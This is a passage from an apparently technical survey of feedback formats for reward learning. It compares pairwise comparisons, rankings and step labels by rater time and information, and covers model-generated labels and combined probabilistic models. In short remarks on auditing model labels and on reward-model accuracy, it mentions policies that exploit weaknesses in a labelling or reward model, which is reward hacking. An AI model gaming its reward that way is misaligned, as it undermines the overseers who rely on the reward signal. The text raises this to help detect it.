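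In both tasks, marking the best part took the longest, and people found it the hardest and most frustrating. With the lander, choosing between two videos took longer than giving a thumbs up or down and felt harder, and people were less confident in their answers. This fits the cost model, since they had to watch two videos instead of one. But longer questions aren't always less pleasant. People still preferred choosing between videos to giving a thumbs up or down, and participants in the SeqRank study preferred questions that reused a clip they already knew.

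Koppol and colleagues also measured mental load by asking people to press a key whenever a circle turned pink. The results did not match what people reported. In the image task, they reacted fastest while marking regions, the format they rated hardest.

The study is only indirect evidence about rankings and step labels. People ranked at most two items. They also marked the best stretch of a landing, which requires searching the whole trajectory, whereas labelling steps in order takes one small decision at a time. Each person answered only five questions per format, too few to show fatigue.

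There is very little evidence on fatigue. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* reports that one of seven participants disengaged while comparing and two of seven while scoring, and takes this difference of one person as a sign that comparing is less tiring. Zhao and colleagues repeated 30 pairs for each expert and got the same answer 78% to 93% of the time, but these figures don't show whether the experts became less consistent as they went on. No published study appears to have followed raters through hours of ranking or step labelling to see when their accuracy drops.

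### Choosing questions that people can answer

A designer can also get more from each minute of feedback by choosing better questions. Bıyık and colleagues choose the question whose answer should give the most information about the reward. They developed this method because an earlier one, *volume removal*, could favour questions that nobody can answer.

Volume removal chooses the question that should rule out the most candidate reward functions. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with two identical trajectories gets the highest possible score, even though the person can only guess the answer. In practice, the search usually stops before it finds this question, but many of the questions it does find are nearly as bad.

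Volume removal can rate two questions about a robot's reward as equally good when only one of them is informative. In one example, every candidate reward predicts that the person will choose either trajectory with equal probability in the first question, so the answer carries no information. In the second question, half of the candidates predict the first trajectory with certainty and the other half predict the second with certainty, so the answer carries 1 bit.

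In a user study, 15 people answered questions in two simulations and 12 answered questions with a real robot. Each person got 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. In all three settings, people rated the questions chosen to be informative as easier. In the simulations, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions.

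The method can also take the rater's time into account. It gives each question $Q$ a cost $c(Q)$ and asks the one with the largest value of

$$I(\theta; Y \mid Q) - c(Q),$$

where $\theta$ is the unknown reward and $Y$ is the answer. If even the best question has a negative value, the robot stops asking. Suppose the designer sets the price of a minute at 0.1 bit. A pair that takes 2.2 minutes and carries 0.37 bit is worth $0.37 - 0.22 = 0.15$, so the robot asks. Later, when it can already predict most answers, the same pair might carry only 0.03 bit, and its value falls to −0.19. Bıyık and colleagues prove that stopping at this point is optimal. Answers about the same reward overlap, so a question that isn't worth its price now can't be expected to become worth it later.

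A designer with a fixed number of rater hours should compare formats by bits per minute rather than by subtracting the cost. Subtraction gives the ranking of nine in the first table a value of $4.5 - 1.2 = 3.3$, about 22 times that of the pair, largely because the ranking is a longer question. The ranking yields only about twice as many bits per minute as the pair.

The method is also limited because it assumes that raters find a question hard only when the two returns are close. Two proofs can differ greatly in quality and still be hard to compare if the fatal error in one is subtle. For this reason, the convincing wrong solutions that Lightman and colleagues picked for step labelling probably took raters longer and led to more mistakes.

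### When a model gives the labels

Human preference data is so expensive that many teams do without it, and teams new to this kind of training often use feedback from a model instead. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, with the data typically delivered over six weeks. He expects teams to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones because of quality problems.

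When a model gives the feedback instead of people, rating time no longer limits the choice of format, because a model doesn't tire and can process nine responses in seconds. The main concern becomes repeated errors. Random mistakes by different people partly cancel out, but a model that misjudges one proof is likely to misjudge similar ones in the same way.

*Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) describes a test in which a model checked each proof eight times and passed it only if no check found an error. People then judged a sample of 600 proofs. They rejected 8.7% of those that had passed and accepted 18.1% of those that had failed. They accepted 68% of the proofs in which only one check had found an error, so the strict rule also discards many sound proofs.

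Eight checks by one model are not independent. The published rates imply that about one flawed proof in 14 passed all eight. If the checks were independent and each missed half of all errors, only one in 256 would have passed. For the same reason, agreement between models is weak evidence of accuracy. In *Annotrace*, a tool for labelling agents' steps, Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) report that two models agreed on 91% of labels, but both may make the same mistakes.

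Comparisons with people are more informative, and models often do well in them. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models and crowd workers with the human coders on text-labelling tasks from 14 papers. Models agreed with the coders more than crowd workers did, averaging 0.33 against 0.20 on a scale similar to kappa, though neither figure is high. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), a model annotated 626 reasoning traces and three experts reviewed 25 of them. The experts agreed with the model on 95.7% of labels and with one another on 92.6%.

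In many projects, a model drafts the labels and people correct them. For *Failure as a Process* (2026), a model drafted labels for trajectories with more than 63,000 steps, because labelling them all by hand would have cost too much. Two people then reviewed each failed trajectory in full and decided every label. Their kappa ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, but both had seen the same draft, which may have biased them towards the same answers. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) shows experts a model's guess at the first wrong step in a proof and tells them not to trust it. *AgentProcessBench* gives its raters similar instructions. Agreement between raters can't show whether such warnings work, since raters misled by the same draft can also agree. A better test would give some raters no draft and compare their labels with those of the other raters.

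Draft labels from a model save time on simpler tasks. In *AnnoABSA* (2026), eight people labelled the opinions expressed in short texts, and a model's suggestions cut the average time from 34.8 to 24.2 seconds. *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026) reports that labelling took 24 hours when people checked a model's labels, against an estimated 69 hours by hand. Neither task required the rater to follow a long argument, and checking whether a proof step is valid may take as long with a draft as without one.

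When a model does all the labelling, people still need to audit it, but the audit doesn't have to grow with the dataset. Estimating an error rate of about 10% to within three percentage points takes around 380 randomly chosen labels, whether the model has produced ten thousand or ten million. If each label comes from a different trajectory, and each trajectory takes 20 minutes as in *Counsel*, the audit would take about 130 hours.

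People have to repeat the audit as the policy changes. A random sample is also a poor way to catch reward hacking, since the first outputs that exploit a weakness in the labelling model may be rare. Raters are more likely to find them among the highest-scoring outputs, so they should spend some of their time checking those.

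## The formats compared and combined in one learner

Raters could compare some trajectories, rank others and label the steps of a few. A single reward model could learn from all their answers, but it would need a common way to interpret them.

### One formula for every answer

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan treat any piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options. The person tends to pick options with a high reward but sometimes slips. To describe a format, one has to state the options, the behaviour each option stands for, and a *rationality coefficient* $\beta$ for how reliably people choose. If option $c$ stands for behaviour with reward $r(c)$, the probability that a rater picks it is

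$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta r(c')}} ,$$

where the sum runs over all the options. At $\beta = 0$ the rater picks at random. When two returns differ by 1, the rater picks the better one 52% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$, 73% at $\beta = 1$ and 95% at $\beta = 3$.

For a pairwise comparison, the options are the two trajectories, and the formula is the Bradley–Terry model with every return multiplied by $\beta$. A ranking can be treated as the series of choices in the Plackett–Luce model, and the formula applies to each choice, again with every score multiplied by $\beta$. The whole ranking can't be treated as a single choice, because the formula needs a reward for each option and an ordering of several trajectories has none.

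With a step label, the rater sees one action and answers "good" or "bad", so the alternative is hidden. Jeon and colleagues suggest that praise stands for what the robot did and criticism for what the person had expected it to do. They apply this to whole trajectories, but they also allow choices between single actions, judged by long-run value. Putting the two together gives

$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{e^{\beta Q(s,a)} + e^{\beta Q(s,a')}} ,$$

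where $a$ is the robot's action and $a'$ the expected one. This is close to the reading of a label as an advantage. The learner has to guess $a'$, and a wrong guess distorts everything it learns from the label. For a step in a written solution, the alternative could be a step that is only just acceptable, with a fixed value $b$. The probability of "good" is then $1/(1+e^{-\beta(r-b)})$, which is how a process reward model turns a score into a probability.

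If the answers are independent once the reward is known, their probabilities multiply, so a team can train one reward model on all three formats by summing their usual losses. This assumption fails when one rater both compares a trajectory and labels its steps, because misreading the trajectory affects both answers.

### When every format gets the same coefficient

With a single format, $\beta$ hardly matters to a neural reward model, because the model can double all its scores to offset halving $\beta$. The coefficients matter once two formats share a model. Suppose raters choose with $\beta = 1$ when they compare pairs but with $\beta = 0.5$ when they rank nine responses, because they take less care over each place. If two returns differ by 1, the better trajectory wins 73% of the direct comparisons but is placed higher in only 62% of the rankings. A learner that assumes one coefficient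 for both formats will estimate a difference between the values the two formats imply, and will give the rankings too much weight and the comparisons too little.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues tested the effect of wrong coefficients. They used demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, in which a rater picks the moment when a trajectory should end. An emergency stop resembles a first-error label because both mark a position in one trajectory. Simulated raters judged routes across a grid of coloured tiles, and the learner had to work out the reward for each colour. The rewards had a fixed overall size, so the learner couldn't make up for a wrong coefficient by rescaling them.

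One version of the learner assumed $\beta = 1$. Another first estimated $\beta$ from 20 answers about rewards it already knew. When raters made many mistakes, the second version did much better than the first, and almost as well as a learner given the true $\beta$.

Overestimating $\beta$ did more harm than underestimating it. The two-step cup task shows why. A jerky lift is worth −1 under reward P and +2 under reward Q. Suppose the learner considers P and Q equally likely, and a rater who compares the jerk with a neutral step worth 0 calls it bad.

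| Assumed $\beta$ | Learner's confidence in P after one "bad" |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% |
| 1 | 86% |
| 3 | 99.7% |

If the rater pressed the wrong key and Q is correct, the learner with $\beta = 3$ now assigns almost all its probability to the wrong reward. When the rater never errs, the true reward fits the answers at least as well as any other, whatever coefficient the learner assumes. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise choosing a lower coefficient when in doubt.

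That advice is safer for interpreting answers than for choosing questions. In one simulation where comparisons were very reliable ($\beta = 10$) and demonstrations very unreliable ($\beta = 0.1$), using the correct coefficients to choose questions was particularly important, because the coefficients determine which format looks worth asking for.

Real raters' mistakes aren't purely random, and fitting the coefficient $\beta$ can compensate for only some of them. Ghosal and colleagues simulated raters who gave too much weight to immediate rewards and to intense moments. With $\beta = 1$, the learner lost 37% of the possible improvement over a random policy. It lost 11% with a fitted $\beta$ and 5% with an exact model of the biases. Fitting $\beta$ didn't help when raters were too optimistic about what would happen next.

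### Six kinds of feedback on ten tasks

The broadest comparison of formats here comes from Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. They simulated six kinds of feedback on ten tasks. In six of the tasks a simulated body learns to run, walk, hop or swim, one uses a robot arm, and three involve driving a car in traffic. For each task they recorded agents at various stages of training and cut the recordings into 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps.

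Two of the six kinds concern *clusters*. A program sorted all the recorded state-action pairs into 10,000 groups of about 50 similar pairs and averaged each group into one representative pair.

| Feedback | What the simulated rater supplies | How the reward model uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a segment | Predicts the score |
| Comparison | The better of two segments | Bradley–Terry loss |
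| Demonstration | An expert's segment | Should beat random behaviour |
| Correction | An expert's attempt from the same starting point | Should beat the original segment |
| Description | The average true reward of a cluster | Predicts the reward |
| Descriptive preference | The better of two clusters | Bradley–Terry loss |

The list of feedback types doesn't include rankings, and descriptions are the type closest to step labels. Metz and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each type, froze it and then trained agents on its scores.

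Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations worked best in the swimming task. Other formats matched or beat ordinary comparisons across the tasks. No format solved every task, and on the swimmer and a four-legged robot, agents did much worse than those trained on the true reward.

Descriptions could be expected to do well, since each one gives the reward model a number for the quantity the policy trains on. The success of descriptive preferences is more informative because they are two-way choices, like ordinary comparisons, but concern single state-action pairs instead of 50-step segments. This suggests that much of the gain came from avoiding credit assignment rather than from using numbers. Christiano and colleagues found, by contrast, that comparing single frames took more answers than comparing clips. But Metz and colleagues had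 plenty of answers, and each cluster summarised many moments.

They then added noise to the rewards they used to generate the feedback. Descriptions held up best, although they degraded badly in the swimming task. Noise reduced the match with the true reward more for ratings and comparisons. A moderate amount of noise sometimes improved the agents, especially with corrections, perhaps because it made the reward model less likely to fit tiny differences between similar segments. The noise flipped comparisons mainly when two segments were close in quality, so the experiment did not cover careless errors such as pressing the wrong button.

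Reward models that matched the true reward more closely did not reliably produce better agents. On the four-legged robot, the scores followed the true reward closely but the agents were weak. On a simulated humanoid, some agents came close to the expert although the match was poor. Potential shaping may explain the humanoid result, since it can change the reward of every step without changing the best policy. Conversely, a model can be right almost everywhere but wrong in the few situations that a policy learns to exploit. A team that compares formats by the accuracy of their reward models may therefore choose the wrong one.

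Metz and colleagues also put the six reward models' scores on a common scale and averaged them. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the average matched the best single format. On Walker2d, a two-legged walker, it did no better than the typical single format, and weighting each model by its confidence didn't reliably fix this. In an earlier trial on the runner, combinations that left out corrections, the weakest format there, beat every individual format they included. A plain average weights a bad model as heavily as a good one, whereas training one model on all the answers weights each format by its coefficient.

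The simulation gave every format the same number of answers, not the same amount of effort. At the three to five seconds that Christiano and colleagues measured for short clips, 10,000 comparisons take about 8 to 14 hours. If a description took 20 seconds, the same hours would yield only 1,500 to 2,500 of them. This could reverse the result, because comparisons did relatively well when Metz and colleagues reduced the number of answers, while descriptions and ratings got noticeably worse. (The test was hard on descriptions, since it dropped clusters at random instead of forming fewer, larger ones.)

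Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions are hard to collect from people. The average of 50 robot poses may be a pose the robot never takes, and a rater would have to assign a number to the reward of a single instant. A good-or-bad step label is much easier to give but contains much less information, so the results for descriptions are closer to an upper limit for step labels than to an estimate.

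### Turning mixed feedback into orderings

Demonstrations are hard to use in the reward-rational formula, because the person implicitly chooses from every possible trajectory and no program can sum over all of them. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) avoids this sum by using only trajectories already recorded. Its method, LEOPARD, turns each piece of feedback into a *partial ordering*, which ranks some trajectories above others and leaves the rest unordered. A comparison places one segment above another. A good demonstration is placed above everything the agent has done, and a demonstration of failure is placed below all of it.

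The probability of an ordering is a product with one factor for each trajectory $\tau_i$:

$$\frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)} + \sum_{\tau_k \text{ below } \tau_i} e^{\beta R(\tau_k)}} .$$

Suppose a person shows the robot two ways to carry the cup and says the first is better. The robot has also made two attempts. The reward model scores the demonstrations at 2 and 1 and both attempts at 0. With $\beta = 1$, the first demonstration ranks above the other three trajectories with probability 0.61, and the second ranks above the two attempts with probability 0.58. The attempts aren't ranked above anything, so they add no factors, and the probability of the ordering is the product of these two, 0.35. If the person had ranked all four trajectories, the formula would be the Plackett–Luce model.

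LEOPARD keeps each comparison as its own ordering, so the method still works when answers contradict each other. If the total ranking loss falls below $\log 2$, every factor is above one half, so the reward model ranks every ordered pair in the same order as the feedback.

The learner could include step labels in the mixture by ranking every step labelled "good" above every step labelled "bad". The paper lists a version of this for labels on whole trajectories but doesn't test it. Converting step labels this way would discard some information, since a solution whose steps are all good would produce no ordering by itself. A rater's standards may also differ between the situations in which the good and bad steps occurred.

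Brown, Ek and Mullins tested LEOPARD with simulated feedback on four tasks, with 16 runs for each setting. When both demonstrations and comparisons were available, it beat the usual method of training on demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards. On HalfCheetah it scored 5,650, compared with 1,540 for the best version of that method. Part of the advantage may come from rankings of the demonstrations, which only LEOPARD could use.

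They also varied the mixture of formats. Each mixture used only a fraction of the feedback that each format had when used alone, so adding one format meant using less of another. The table shows the final true reward.

| Feedback | HalfCheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Good demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
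| Comparisons and good demonstrations | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Good and bad demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

No mixture performed best in all four tasks, and many differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Combining comparisons with good demonstrations consistently worked well. Replacing some good demonstrations with bad ones helped in Cliff Walking, where the main thing to learn is to avoid falling, but hurt in the other three tasks, so more variety is not an advantage in itself.

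### How much ambiguity each kind removes

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measure how informative feedback is without training a neural network. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the teacher never errs. Each answer then rules out some combinations of weights, and the volume of the remaining combinations measures the ambiguity.

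In Larian and colleagues' small grid-world example, demonstrations left the least ambiguity after five answers of one kind, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. Comparisons had roughly caught up with demonstrations by 15 to 20 answers, and with unlimited answers they left the least ambiguity. Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons beat each of the other three kinds, except in degenerate environments, because anything a demonstration, correction or stop reveals can be stated as one trajectory being at least as good as another, and comparisons can supply all such statements.

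They did not test rankings or step labels, but the argument has implications for both. An error-free ranking of $K$ trajectories is equivalent to $K-1$ comparisons between neighbours, so each answer removes more ambiguity than a single comparison, but the same ambiguity remains at the end. Step labels that report a step's own reward can separate P from Q, and the proof doesn't apply to them because it covers only statements about two whole trajectories.

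The choice of question can also matter more than the format. Larian and colleagues tested random questions in a world with pools of lava and found that emergency stops were more informative than comparisons. People stop the agent just before it enters the lava, whereas two random trajectories seldom differ in whether they touch it. A first-error label shares this advantage because it marks where something went wrong.

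Even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous in another, as with the stabiliser fitted to the robot's arm. Larian and colleagues therefore wrote an algorithm that first picks environments that reveal different parts of the reward, then picks questions within them. In ten environments not used for teaching, the learned policies were at or close to the best possible, while policies learned from the same number of randomly chosen questions fell further short. Because the algorithm needs a teacher who already knows the true reward, it shows how informative a set of questions could be, but not how to find one without that knowledge.

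### Choosing the format of the next question

Once every format has a probability formula, a system can work out in advance how much it is likely to learn from each question. Jeon and colleagues propose asking for the format with the highest expected information gain. In their simulated grid worlds, a learner that could choose between demonstrations and comparisons at each turn ended with less ambiguity and lower regret than one with demonstrations alone. It also reached that result in fewer queries than one with comparisons alone.

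They mention that formats differ in human time but leave the cost out of their experiments. Choosing by bits per minute would take it into account. The system would ask for the format $f$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{I(\theta; Y_f)}{T_f},$$

where $I(\theta; Y_f)$ is the expected information, given everything learned so far, and $T_f$ is the time the answer takes. The table applies the rule to the earlier cost model for long written responses. The figures for late in training are assumptions. They describe a reward model that has learned to spot most wrong steps by itself but still can't tell which of several sound responses people prefer.

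| Format | Minutes | Early: bits | Early: bits per minute | Late: bits | Late: bits per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 2.2 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| Ranking of four | 4.8 | 1.4 | 0.29 | 0.7 | 0.15 |
| Ten step labels | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.79 | 0.3 | 0.11 |

The system would begin with step labels and later switch to rankings. To use the rule, a team would need estimates of $\beta$ and $T_f$ for each format, which it could get from a short trial on items with known answers. It would also need a reward model with reliable uncertainty estimates, which are difficult to get from neural networks. The rule also treats all information about the reward as equally useful, although the results of Metz and colleagues suggest that a closer match to the reward doesn't always produce a better policy.

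When people choose the feedback format themselves, their choice also carries information. If someone switches a robot off instead of correcting it, that suggests a small adjustment would not have fixed the planned movement. Jeon and colleagues call this choice of format a *meta-choice* and show how to include it in the same formula.

Ghosal and colleagues tested automatic selection with feedback from seven people. Each person gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions, using slippery controls that made demonstrating difficult. For each reward, they estimated the coefficients from the person's answers about the other four. The system selected from both formats, apparently among answers already collected. It learned much better rewards with the fitted coefficients than with every coefficient set to $\beta = 1$. For comparisons alone, fitting made little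 difference because people answered them almost perfectly.

The study had only seven participants, but it supports measuring reliability separately for each format. It included neither rankings nor step labels. The system also did not account for how long each answer took or how tiring it was, so the study did not test selection by gain per unit of effort.
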